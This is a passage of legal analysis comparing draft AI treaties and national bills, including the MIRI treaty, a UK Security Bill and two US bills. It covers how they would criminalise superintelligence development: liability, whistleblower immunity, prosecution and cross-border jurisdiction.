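The restrictions would cover a student who found a way to train language models 5 per cent faster, even if the student tested it only on a laptop, because the method would improve the efficiency of AI development. A state that turned these restrictions directly into offences might repeat a problem the United States had with its 1998 statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The statute, which the MIRI treaty's commentary cites as a precedent for regulating private industry, copied the convention's very broad definition of a chemical weapon. Prosecutors used it against Carol Anne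 Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the door and mailbox of her husband's lover and given the woman a minor burn on the thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because it did not think Congress had meant the statute to cover such a local crime.

Article VIII also forbids helping with banned research, for example by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. As written, this prohibition applies to member states, not private people. The commentary on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site explains that the list should make each state responsible for its part when a company in one country hires an employee in another to operate chips in a third. This works only if states also stop private people from helping, but the treaty's only clear requirement is that they prevent the research itself. In the United States, a law against publishing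 or teaching ideas would face a First Amendment challenge. In the closest precedent, the government tried in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

### The presumption that unauthorised training aims at superintelligence

Under Article II of the MIRI treaty, member states are to presume that a developer has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if it trains an AI in violation of the limits in Article IV and without the agency's explicit authorisation. The text provides no way for the developer to rebut this presumption.

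The presumption matters most in Article XII, which allows states to take "Protective Actions" against activities aimed at developing ASI. These can include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The presumption would let a government establish that aim with credible evidence of a training run's size and lack of authorisation, without having to show what the developer was trying to build. The response would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

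States could reasonably make such an assumption about one another, because a training run might finish before they could prove the motive behind it. The assumption is harder to justify against a defendant in a criminal court. Suppose a company trains a model for predicting protein structures on 2 × 10^24 FLOP without asking for permission. It has broken the limit, but nobody believes it was trying to build something that could destroy humanity. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. If an American statute required jurors to assume that a defendant aimed to create superintelligence, courts would probably reject it for the same reason.

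The treaty limits the presumption to its own purposes, so no state would have to copy it into criminal law. A better statute would make it an offence to knowingly exceed the training limit without authorisation. The developer's ultimate aim would not affect guilt, though a judge might consider it at sentencing.

### Penalties for research but not for training

Only Article IX of the MIRI treaty requires states to impose penalties. Each state must create or empower a national agency to "impose penalties to deter domestic researchers and organizations from conducting Restricted Research". The penalties must be proportionate to the severity of the violation and should be severe enough to deter people, but the treaty sets no minimum or maximum. If the agency lacks the power to impose penalties, the state must pass or amend laws to grant it.

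This clause does not require states to use criminal law. In many countries an agency can impose fines but only a court can send someone to prison, so a duty placed on an agency fits civil penalties more naturally. The drafters thought the penalties might need to be severe, and their commentary suggests using the enforcement chapter of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a template. Under that act, people who shared nuclear secrets with treasonous intent could face imprisonment or death. But the commentary is not binding, and a state that fined every offender heavily could claim to have complied.

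The clause also has a drafting mistake. "Restricted Research" includes both banned research and controlled research, which is lawful under monitoring. Read literally, Article IX requires states to use penalties to deter controlled research that Article VIII lets them allow. The drafters presumably meant to cover only banned research and controlled research done without the required monitoring.

Article IV has no equivalent for training runs. States must ban runs above the limits, must not permit any company or person to conduct them, and must report and halt any they discover, but the treaty does not require states to penalise whoever was responsible. Under the general ban in Article I, states also promise only not to develop or deploy ASI and not to permit it. The article uses the words "prohibit and prevent", as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

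Treating research and training differently produces strange results. A company that repeated the DeepSeek-V3 training run from DeepSeek's detailed published description would use three times the permitted computation without necessarily improving any method. Its state would have to stop the run but could let everyone involved go unpunished. The same state would have to penalise the student with the 5 per cent improvement if the agency had banned that line of work. In practice many illegal runs would include some new technique, and the state would then have to penalise the research involved, but it would be simpler to penalise the training.

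A plausible explanation for the omission is that a state could prevent most illegal training runs by controlling the hardware, since large runs need thousands of chips and the MIRI treaty would put almost all of these in monitored facilities. Research, however, may need only a few people and ordinary computers, so the researchers themselves are the obvious point of control. According to the commentary on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, the leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical, so governments could keep track of many of them. The commentary also proposes rewards, modelled on a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

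The drafters recognise that, despite the hardware controls, someone might secretly assemble loose chips into a cluster larger than the 16 H100s that may go unmonitored. They estimate that even 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two years. This is less than half the time given earlier because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic. The risk of prison may deter someone from building a hidden cluster more effectively than inspections, since inspectors would not know the cluster exists.

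MIRI's treaty is more explicit about whom states may not punish. Article X forbids retaliation against whistleblowers who report violations in good faith, and requires states to prevent it, including criminal actions and imprisonment. An engineer who helped with an illegal training run and then reported it would probably claim this protection. A prosecutor could answer that the charge was for the run, not the report, and the treaty does not settle the question. An express promise of immunity for the first participant to come forward would encourage more reports.

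If a state ignored its obligations, the executive council could call for sanctions, demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or recommend Protective Actions. These measures would put pressure on a government that refused to penalise banned research, but not on one that promptly stopped every illegal run without punishing anyone, since that government would have met its obligations.

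### Where the MIRI agreement differs from the MIRI treaty

The MIRI agreement of November 2025 keeps the figures of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, the presumption about unauthorised training and the duty to penalise restricted research. It differs in who is in charge and how much it restricts below the ceiling.

| | MIRI treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Membership and control | Open to all states; a council of 15, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, usually decides by majority | A coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto |
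| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Reported in advance; 30 days without a reply counts as approval, unless the agency extends the period | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Improvements to training methods | Restricted if they would make models more capable or AI more efficient | Restricted if they would significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed |
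| Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery | No general exception | Expressly permitted unless it advances general abilities towards ASI |
| Interviews with researchers | By the international agency | By the United States and China, possibly with the researcher's own government overseeing them |

The narrower research rule would be a fairer basis for punishment. The student with the 5 per cent improvement would probably be safe, because the change is neither significant nor dramatic. But those words are vague, and a researcher might not know whether a project was forbidden until the coalition's technical body ruled on it. The rule would give medical researchers a clearer answer than the treaty would.

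The agreement's approval rule also makes the offence clearer, because a developer either has a signed approval or does not. Under the MIRI treaty, a developer in the middle band might start a run after a month of silence and honestly believe that it had permission.

Under the treaty, each state "shall" prohibit and prevent the development of ASI, and penalties "shall be" proportionate. The agreement often uses the present tense, so each party "prohibits and prevents" and the penalties "are" proportionate. Treaty lawyers normally use "shall" for binding duties and choose other forms when governments want only a political commitment. The change does not by itself make the duty optional, since other parts of the agreement keep "shall", but a reluctant government could use it to argue that the duty is not binding. The veto would help such a government more, because if the United States or China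 failed to penalise a company for banned research, it could block a decision against itself by the coalition's executive council.

MIRI has not given punishment much prominence since then. Its *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to stop states from developing technologies that may lead to superintelligence, much as nuclear non-proliferation agreements restrict nuclear weapons. The *Summary* describes Article IX as domestic measures that make it possible to verify the research restrictions. When MIRI republished the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026, it still acknowledged in the abstract that the political will for the agreement did not exist.

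### The drafts on the scale

| Draft | What it bans | Strongest clause about private people |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty, 2023 | Systems above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI and ASI | Promise not to permit |
| Competition brief, 2023 | Models above 500 million parameters; large-scale research to make AI more capable | Duty to use criminal law, for developing general AI or ASI only |
| Conditional AI safety treaty, 2025 | Development that safety institutes have paused | Promise not to permit |
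| MIRI treaty and MIRI agreement, 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP, post-training above 10^23, banned research, ASI | Duty to penalise, for restricted research only; promise not to permit, for training and ASI |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993, for comparison | Chemical weapons | Duty to use criminal law, for everything the convention forbids to states |

The clearest instruction to use criminal law comes from a student competition. MIRI could match it by adding a paragraph to Article IV that requires each state to make it a criminal offence to knowingly conduct or order a training run above the limits without authorisation, and to apply that offence to its own citizens abroad. Covering citizens abroad matters because AI researchers move easily between countries and can operate computers remotely. The drafters borrowed much from the Chemical Weapons Convention, including its inspections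 and the structure of its governing bodies. Their commentary does not mention the duty in the Convention's Article VII to enact penal legislation. It cites Article VII only for a rule on precursor chemicals, which is in Article VI.

### Whether seeking superintelligence could become a crime against humanity

In a footnote to Article IX, MIRI suggests that states might expand the concept of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth", which would be a much heavier form of criminal liability. The footnote cites the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, but gives its date as 1988 instead of 1998. The MIRI agreement repeats the suggestion and the wrong date.

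The Rome Statute's present definition of a crime against humanity would not cover AI research. It lists acts such as murder, enslavement and torture, committed knowingly as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Training a model is not on the list. The last item, "other inhumane acts" of a similar character, covers only acts that cause great suffering or serious injury. A failed attempt to build ASI would not have caused such harm, and the courts might not survive a successful one. The statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy.

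MIRI's wording would also need work before it could serve as a definition. The phrase "at the expense of the people of Earth" might mean that the researcher must intend or expect harm. Hardly any developer would then be guilty, since most say they are building something useful. Alternatively, the harm might be a question of fact for the court. The prosecution would then have to prove that superintelligence would be disastrous, and judges would have to rule on the central scientific dispute in the field. The prosecution could not rely on the treaty's presumption about unauthorised training either, because the Rome Statute gives defendants a right not to have the burden of proof reversed.

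Changing the Rome Statute takes years. The founding states included the crime of aggression in 1998 without defining it, agreed on a definition in 2010 and allowed the court to try it only from July 2018. Any member state can propose an amendment, but if the members cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of them (about 84 of roughly 125) must vote for it. An amendment to the list or definition of crimes then binds only the members that ratify it. The court cannot try the new crime if a national of any other member commits it or if it takes place on that member's territory.

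In 2017 the court's member states added the use of laser weapons designed to blind people to its list of war crimes. The MIRI treaty's commentary cites an earlier ban on these lasers as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before it spreads. But the war crime covers only using the lasers in armed conflict, not designing them, so punishing research before anyone has used the result would be a much larger step.

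The court's membership is a worse obstacle, because the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are all outside it. The United States signed the statute in 2000 but never ratified it, and in 2025 it imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges. The court can try people from non-member states for crimes they commit on a member's territory, so it could in principle try an American who commits a war crime in Britain. When members added new war crimes, however, they recorded an understanding that nationals of non-member states would have the same protection from prosecution as nationals of members that had not accepted the change. If they did so again, the court could not try an American working at a London laboratory under the amendment, even after Britain had ratified it.

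The UN Security Council can refer cases from non-member states to the court, as it did with Sudan in 2005 and Libya in 2011. The United States, China and Russia could each veto a referral. An amendment would therefore expose researchers in Britain, France, Japan or Canada to prosecution if those countries accepted it, but not those at OpenAI in San Francisco or DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

Oscar Pearce, a researcher at the Australian National University's law college, points out in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) that the court tries only individuals, although companies are likely to be the main targets of AI rules. Pearce adds that people may see genocide and war crimes as far more heinous than a developer's attempt to push the limits of permitted research. Pearce thinks states are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court.

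Pearce still finds parts of the court's design worth copying. One is complementarity, the rule that the court takes a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. Another is the statute's detailed rules on cooperation between states. A single illegal training run might involve a company in one country, engineers in a second and a data centre in a third, and a prosecutor would need evidence from all three. Pearce also worries that a company could break the rules in one country and profit from the resulting model in another.

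An ordinary treaty could adopt both ideas without using an international court. States could promise to share evidence, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already do, and to prosecute or extradite anyone on their territory who had broken the training limits. The 1984 UN Convention against Torture has the same prosecute-or-extradite rule for torture. The United States and China belong to both conventions, so neither would be accepting an unfamiliar kind of obligation. An American engineer found in another member state could still face trial there, in a national court.

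## Who could be charged and who would bring the case

Under all these drafts, national prosecutors would bring the criminal cases. Training a large model takes hundreds of people and usually several organisations, so a prosecutor would first have to decide whom to charge: the company, its directors, its engineers, the firm that rented out the chips or perhaps a government department.

### When a company is guilty

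In ControlAI's draft of the UK Security Bill, a "person" can be an individual, a company, a partnership or an unincorporated association, so a hobbyists' club could be a defendant.

The draft has no rule for deciding what a company intended. English courts would therefore apply the general law, which has traditionally attributed to a company only the intentions of its most senior people. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket charged more than the advertised price for washing powder because its manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager's mistake was not Tesco's, because a branch manager was too junior to represent the company.

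In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for fraud and other economic crimes, so that a company is guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within their authority. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed to extend this to every offence. Suppose a research manager at an AI company tells a team to make a model better at breaking into networks, without telling the board. The company might well be innocent under the traditional rule, but under the wider rule it would be guilty if the manager had a significant part in running a substantial part of the business.

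American courts convict companies more readily. Since *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held companies guilty of crimes that employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. If the 2024 CAIP bill were law and one engineer knowingly exceeded a permit's limit on computation to meet a deadline, the company could be guilty of a felony, even if its managers had forbidden it.

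### Employees and directors under section 22

Section 22 of the UK Security Bill treats individuals as having committed another person's offence if they are "wholly or partly responsible" for it or take part in activities that contribute to it.

Section 22 goes well beyond the ordinary law on accomplices. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that an accomplice intended to help or encourage the crime. Section 22 requires no such proof. It is also broader than the clause that British statutes normally use for company directors. For example, under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a director is guilty of the company's offence only if the director consented to it, knowingly let it happen or was neglectful.

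Suppose a company deliberately trains a model to attack networks. A finance officer pays for the chips, a recruiter hires the hacking specialists and a data engineer collects examples of successful break-ins. Because all three contributed, each could face a charge that carries life imprisonment, although a judge would consider their role in sentencing. A cook in the staff canteen would probably not face the charge, because feeding the engineers is not really taking part in their work.

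The prosecutor must still prove that someone else committed an offence. If the training run was lawful, the finance officer cannot be guilty under section 22. But the other person need not be on trial, so a court could convict the engineer even if the company had since closed down.

### Whether an employee must prove all three defences

Section 22(2) gives individuals a defence with three parts. They must show:

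- that they had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might amount to an offence or contribute to one;
- that they could not reasonably have known that they were doing so;
- that they took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

The word "and" joins the three parts of the defence, so on an ordinary reading an individual needs all of them. The recklessness offence in section 7 also supports this reading. The defence is available on any charge under the Act, not only to people accused of contributing to someone else's crime, so if one part were enough, a reckless developer could be acquitted by showing that they never intended to build ASI. The recklessness offence would then hardly ever apply to individuals.

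The second part of the defence, whether the person could reasonably have known about the offence, matters most in practice. People who could not reasonably have known will rarely have intended the offence, and could sensibly have done little more to avoid it. People who could have known will lose the defence whatever their intentions. Employees therefore face something close to a negligence standard, while the company is guilty of the main offence only if it acted intentionally or recklessly. A junior engineer could be less at fault than the executive who ordered the work and still commit a crime that carries a life sentence.

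The word "might" narrows the defence further. Once the Act was in force and in the news, anybody working on a general-purpose model at a leading laboratory could reasonably know that the work might contribute to an offence. Even if the data engineer asked the legal department and received a written assurance, she could still fail the second part, because asking suggests that she was aware of the risk. MPs could avoid this by deleting "or might" and requiring the prosecution to prove that an employee knew about the main offence or was reckless about it.

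It is also unclear how much an employee would have to prove. Normally, "to show" would mean proving the defence on the balance of probabilities. But in *R v Lambert* (2001), most of the Law Lords thought the right to a fair trial required a lighter burden under a drugs law that also carried life imprisonment. The accused only had to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution then had to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. A court would have good reason to read section 22 the same way.

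### Suppliers of computing power

A cloud company that rents chips to an illegal project could be guilty under section 7 of intentionally or recklessly facilitating ASI. Otherwise it risks only a civil penalty for breaking the monitoring rules.

Its staff are in a worse position, because section 22 applies only to individuals. If a technician sets up 5,000 chips for a customer whose stated purpose is "security research", and the customer is training a model to attack networks, the technician has taken part in activities that contributed to an offence and must rely on the three-part defence. To convict the employer, the prosecution would have to prove intention or recklessness, or use the ordinary law on accomplices. It would be fairer to apply the same test to both, especially as the company designs the customer checks and the technician only follows them.

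### Government laboratories

British statutes do not bind the Crown, which includes government departments and the armed forces, unless the text states or necessarily implies that they do. Sections 11 and 16 of the draft bind the Crown to Parts 2 and 3, which contain the ban on ASI and the rules on precursors. The Ministry of Defence therefore could not lawfully build a superintelligence, even to keep up with a foreign military.

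Part 4, which contains the fines, inspections and suspension notices, has no such clause, so a department could break the ban without any clear penalty. A fine would achieve little anyway, because one part of the government would be paying another. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 binds the Crown but rules out prosecuting it, and instead lets the High Court declare the Crown's conduct unlawful. It also makes people in the Crown's service subject to the Act like anyone else. ControlAI could copy these provisions almost word for word.

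Even without them, individual officials could probably be defendants, because a civil servant is an ordinary person in criminal law. This may cause trouble for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. To find out how dangerous a model could become, testers sometimes train it further or give it better tools, and see whether it can break into a practice network. If they set out to improve its hacking, they have done what section 7 forbids, and their good purpose is not a defence. The draft allows inspectors to "operate, test and interact with" a company's system but does not exempt them from section 7. Parliament would need to add an exemption for authorised testing in a secure setting.

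The US Ban Act may have the opposite problem, because its ban might not cover the military. According to Sanders and Casar, "no person or entity" could develop or deploy ASI. American courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" might be broad enough to cover the Defense Department, but a court would want clearer evidence that Congress meant to restrict the military. If the ban does not apply to the military, the government could still develop ASI while forbidding everyone else to do so. The sponsors could resolve this by naming federal agencies and their contractors in the definition of who the ban covers.

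### Reporting one's own accident

Section 23 of the UK Security Bill would require the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme within six months of Royal Assent. The scheme is meant to ensure that fear of a charge does not stop developers from reporting accidental or unintended results, including unexpected capabilities in their models.

The protection applies only if the developer has taken the measures that the regulations would specify for avoiding an offence. If the Leeds company in the earlier example had filtered its data and run its tests as required, it could report the first month's jump in hacking skill and expect some protection. The draft leaves the amount of protection to the regulations, which might offer full immunity or only a lighter penalty.

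A company that had forgotten to switch on a filter would have no assurance of protection, so it might keep quiet. But the government would most want to hear from that company, because its model is more likely to have learned something dangerous. A better scheme would give partial protection to careless developers who reported promptly, and full immunity only to careful ones.

The scheme must also reduce the liability of people who help the authorities identify or prosecute someone else, if they come forward before an investigation into them begins. A court can reduce the sentence of any offender who assists the prosecution, even one who comes forward later.

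Two further gaps could deter people from reporting. The offences would come into force three months after Royal Assent, so for up to three months a developer might have to report an accident before the scheme existed. Section 37 also lets the government use information obtained under the Act to prosecute offences, with no exception for what people say about themselves or for answers an inspector has compelled them to give. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that prosecutors had violated a businessman's right to a fair trial by using such compelled answers against him. A judge could exclude the answers, but people would have more confidence before they spoke if a clause in the Act excluded them.

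### Immunity for whistle-blowers

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists whistle-blower protection as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards. Section 24 of ControlAI's draft would help to fill this gap by requiring the Home Secretary to set up a secure and anonymised way to contact a law enforcement authority, apply the existing employment protections in the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, and make it a crime to retaliate against a whistle-blower. A manager who sacked an engineer for reporting an illegal run could then also be charged.

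Whistle-blowers at an AI company may have worked on the project they report, which could make them guilty under section 22. The draft therefore gives immunity to people who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches, but only from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4. The offences of developing and deploying ASI are in Part 2, and automating AI research is an offence under Part 3. Read literally, the immunity would protect an engineer who had hidden records or disobeyed an inspector, but not one who had helped to build ASI.

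An engineer's lawyer could reasonably reply that section 22 is itself in Part 4, so anyone guilty only because of that section is arguably being prosecuted "under this Part". That reading would protect many junior staff, but not someone who committed the main offence directly. Replacing "Part" with "Act" would solve the problem.

The requirement to take reasonable steps may also worry junior staff. A trainee cannot stop a training run, and objecting openly might prompt managers to destroy the evidence. A sensible court would accept that reporting the project was the reasonable step, but the regulations could make this certain.

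### Individuals and whistle-blowers in the American bills

The felonies in the 2024 CAIP bill apply mainly to people who acted knowingly. General federal law would extend them to anyone who intentionally helped commit them. A finance officer who paid for chips without knowing that the agency had refused a permit would not be guilty. Under the British draft, the same officer would have to prove a defence to avoid conviction.

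Directors could be more exposed to the bill's misdemeanours than to its felonies. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem but failed to do so. Courts have used this approach mostly for minor offences under public health laws. A prosecutor might try it against the head of a company that used a frontier model without a permit, but it would not work for the felonies, which require knowledge.

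The CAIP bill also relies heavily on civil claims, which can reach more defendants. Mowshowitz reports that victims and public authorities could sue, and that liability would be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full loss from any one of the companies responsible. The bill makes an exception for genuine errors. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misbehaviour. If a small start-up caused a disaster with a large company's help, the large company might have to pay all the damages even though nobody there had committed a crime.

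Section 17 of the bill protects whistle-blowers, but CAIP's overview of its 2025 bill mentions neither whistle-blowers nor particular kinds of defendant. The US Ban Act's penalties apply to "any person or entity", so an engineer, a director, a chip supplier or a university could face charges. The sponsors' summary includes no special rule for directors, no self-reporting scheme and no immunity for informants. Federal prosecutors could partly make up for this, since they can promise not to charge a cooperative witness and sometimes decline to prosecute companies that report their own crimes. But an engineer would have to negotiate such a promise, probably through a lawyer, instead of relying on a right in the statute.

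### The Home Secretary and the British prosecutors

Under the UK Security Bill, the Home Secretary would be the regulator and could delegate enforcement functions to another public authority under section 31, but would remain responsible for them. A specialist body would probably do the daily work, since few Home Office officials could tell from a training log whether a model had been rewarded for hacking.

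The May 2026 draft does not name a prosecutor, so each part of the United Kingdom would follow its usual procedure.

In England and Wales, the police would investigate and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) would decide whether to charge. The CPS considers whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. The Home Secretary could hand over the results of an inspection but could not order the CPS to prosecute. The police could get a warrant to search an engineer's home, which the bill's inspectors could not enter.

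In Scotland, the Lord Advocate, who heads the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service, would decide whether to prosecute. Only the High Court of Justiciary, the highest Scottish criminal court, could impose a life sentence. Scottish law also requires corroboration, meaning that two independent sources of evidence must support the essential facts of a crime. A whistle-blower's testimony would not be enough on its own, but computer records or internal messages could support it.

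The Public Prosecution Service would handle cases in Northern Ireland, usually after a police investigation. As in the rest of the UK, the prosecutors would be independent of the regulator. Their independence matters because the Home Secretary might be under pressure to justify an unpopular suspension notice and could use a conviction to do so.

### Private prosecutions

In England and Wales, anyone can start a criminal prosecution unless a statute prevents it. Parliament often restricts this right for sensitive crimes by requiring the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, or of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who runs the Crown Prosecution Service. The Official Secrets Act 1989 has a consent requirement, as does the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 for its main offences, but ControlAI's draft does not.

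A campaign group could therefore ask a magistrate to summon the head of an AI company on a charge that carries life imprisonment. A competitor could do the same to damage the company's reputation before a share sale. The magistrate would have to be satisfied that there was at least some evidence of each part of the offence. The case would then go to the Crown Court.

The Director of Public Prosecutions can take over a private prosecution at any time and stop it, and normally does so if the evidence is too weak. This would end most frivolous cases, though perhaps only after weeks of press coverage. Private prosecutors would also struggle to get evidence. They cannot send inspectors into a laboratory, and section 37 restricts the use of what official inspectors find, so their best source would be a disaffected employee.

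Private prosecutions might help if campaigners feared that the authorities would overlook an AI company's offences because ministers wanted its investment. A private case would at least force an official to examine the evidence. But prosecutors with an interest in the outcome can do great harm. The Post Office itself prosecuted around 700 of its branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software, and the courts and Parliament later had to clear them. AI cases would also depend on technical records that few defendants could check for themselves.

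Requiring the DPP's consent would be the best compromise. The Attorney General is a member of the government and so would face the conflict of interest that campaigners fear. The DPP is under the Attorney General's general supervision but makes nearly all decisions independently.

Private prosecution is much harder elsewhere in the United Kingdom. In Scotland it needs the Lord Advocate's agreement or special permission from the High Court, which very rarely gives it. In the best-known modern example, in 1982, the court allowed a Glasgow woman to prosecute her attackers after the authorities had dropped the case. Northern Ireland permits private prosecutions, but the Director of the Public Prosecution Service can take them over.

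### How an American agency refers a case

American law separates the regulator from the prosecutor too. The 2024 CAIP bill would make FAISA the regulator, and the President would choose its head, subject to Senate confirmation. Its senior officials could not own shares in AI companies or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz worried that these rules were too strict. They would make officials less likely to protect a former employer, but would also exclude many of the people best able to spot a crime in a company's records. Someone with experience of legislation told Mowshowitz that an existing agency would handle enforcement better.

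Under the US Ban Act, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban with advice from a board of independent experts. The sponsors' summary gives the department the job of "enforcing a prohibition" but not the power to prosecute. Unless Congress provides otherwise, the Justice Department handles the federal government's court cases. This would also apply to the CAIP bill. The bill's remaining enforcement rules seemed standard to Mowshowitz.

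A case might begin when the agency's staff notice that a company has used more computation than it declared. They gather records and interview employees. If they suspect a crime, they refer the case to the Justice Department in Washington or to the local US Attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for a district. The prosecutors may accept the case, decline it or ask the FBI to investigate further. They can also open a case without a referral, for example after a tip from an employee.

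To charge a felony, the prosecutors must normally persuade a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the evidence in private, that there is probable cause to believe the defendant committed the crime. They can charge a misdemeanour without a grand jury. The agency might meanwhile suspend the company's permit or charter, since it can do so without a conviction.

The agency therefore influences prosecutions mostly by choosing which cases to refer. An executive order of May 2025 told federal agencies to publish guidance on when they would refer breaches of regulations for prosecution, and to consider the harm done, the defendant's possible gain and whether the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. An AI regulator that followed this guidance would probably refer a company that trained a system after being refused permission, but handle a late form itself.

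Politics has more influence over prosecutions in the United States than in Britain. The President can dismiss the Attorney General, who runs the Justice Department, so a President who opposed the ban could discourage prosecutions, and could also pardon offenders. If the department declined a case, campaigners could not bring it themselves, because federal courts do not allow private prosecutions. A later administration could still prosecute within the usual limit of five years, unless the offender had been pardoned. England has no time limit for prosecuting serious offences.

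Jules Robins, who read the CAIP bill at Mowshowitz's request, noted that it would give a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough. Robins feared that confidentiality rules might hinder such a challenge. The deputy could perhaps contest a decision to grant a permit, but could not make the Justice Department prosecute.

### A director in London and a training run in Texas

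Suppose a company director in London approves a training run at a data centre in Texas to make a model better at breaking into networks. The run would violate section 7 of the UK Security Bill if it took place in Britain. Section 38 determines whether the director has committed an offence.

Under the main rule, the activities must take place in the United Kingdom, which they do if a "substantial part" of the "technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" happens there. The chips and the computation are in Texas. If the engineers are there too, the director's lawyer can argue that one signature in London is a tiny part of the project.

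The prosecutor could answer that the list ends with "or", so a substantial part of any one kind of step is enough. Approving the run is an organisational step. If the board also set the budget, chose the technical goals and hired the team in London, most of the organisational steps took place there. On this reading, the project was partly British even though all the chips were American.

Section 38(2) applies only to activities carried out in the United Kingdom, which limits its use to the prosecutor. It covers anyone who "directs, controls or materially influences" those activities, and the court can consider approvals, funding and the power to cancel a project. A director in London who approved a run in Texas would therefore not be covered, although a director in Texas who approved one in Leeds would be.

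Section 7 forbids activities designed to "facilitate" the development of ASI, and the prosecutor might argue, more boldly, that giving approval, which happened entirely in London, is itself such an activity. But section 38(5) treats approvals as evidence that someone directed an activity, which suggests that the drafters saw the approval and the activity as different things. If every approval counted as a separate activity, the territorial limit would do very little to protect people in Britain who worked on foreign projects.

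The prosecution could not rely on section 22 either. It would make the director responsible for the company's offence, but the company has committed no offence under the Act if its activities took place outside the United Kingdom.

A director who only signed the approval would therefore probably be acquitted, and one who flew to Austin to sign it would be safer still. A director who ran the project from London, gave the engineers weekly instructions and had a British team write the training code would probably be guilty. Many real cases would fall between these extremes, and companies could reduce the risk by moving their meetings abroad.

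Parliament could narrow this gap by copying the Chemical Weapons Act, which applies to British nationals and British companies anywhere in the world. That would still miss a French citizen who lived in London and worked for an American company. The Bribery Act 2010 also covers people who ordinarily live in the United Kingdom, and a similar clause would cover the director whatever their nationality.

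The American ban would apply more simply, because the run took place in the United States. American prosecutors could charge the director with helping to commit the offence, but would first have to get the director to the United States. Britain extradites people only for conduct that would also be a serious crime under British law. The director's position would therefore depend on which of the two bills had passed.

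| Bills in force | The London director's likely position |
|---|---|
| UK Security Bill only | Probably not guilty for a single approval; probably guilty if the project was run from London |
| US Ban Act only | Open to an American charge, but safe from extradition while Britain has no equivalent crime; at risk of arrest on a visit to the United States |
| Both | Open to extradition, or to a British charge of conspiracy |

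The conspiracy charge would fall under the Criminal Law Act 1977. People in England who agree to do something in another country can be guilty of conspiracy if the act is a crime in both places. Two directors who agreed in London on the Texas run could face this charge even if section 38 protected them from the main offence. The Attorney General would have to consent, so a campaign group could not bring the case alone.

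Conspiracy and extradition would both require the training run to break both countries' laws, and the British and American bans differ. An ordinary coding assistant trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would violate the American pause but might be legal in Britain, while a small model trained to attack networks could violate section 7 without reaching the American threshold. Even if a run broke both laws, the director could ask a British judge to refuse extradition because much of the conduct took place in Britain. The High Court accepted a similar argument in 2018 when it refused to extradite Lauri Love, a British man accused of hacking American government computers.

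## Prison terms, fines and company dissolution compared

A director who ran a Texas training project from London could face life imprisonment under the UK Security Bill or 20 years under the US Ban Act. The UK bill would fine the director's company, while the US bill would dissolve it. The draft treaties leave the severity of any punishment to the states that join them.

| Draft | Offence or breach | Individuals | Companies |
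|---|---|---|---|
| UK Security Bill | Developing, deploying or operating ASI; pursuing a precursor accelerant | Up to life | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| UK Security Bill | Concealing information; obstructing an inspector; disobeying an inspector, a notice or an emergency direction | Up to 2 years, a fine, or both | Fine with no stated limit |
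| UK Security Bill | Neglecting precautions | Fine, amount left blank | Fine, amount left blank |
| UK Security Bill | Retaliating against a whistle-blower | Fine or prison, amounts left blank | Fine, amount left blank |
| UK Security Bill | Breaking the monitoring rules for computing power | Civil penalty, amount left blank | Civil penalty, amount left blank |
| 2024 CAIP bill | Five felonies | 10 to 25 years | Fine |
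| 2024 CAIP bill | Four misdemeanours | 6 months to 1 year, plus a fine | Fine |
| US Ban Act | Violating or circumventing the ban or the pause | Up to 20 years | "Corporate death penalty" |
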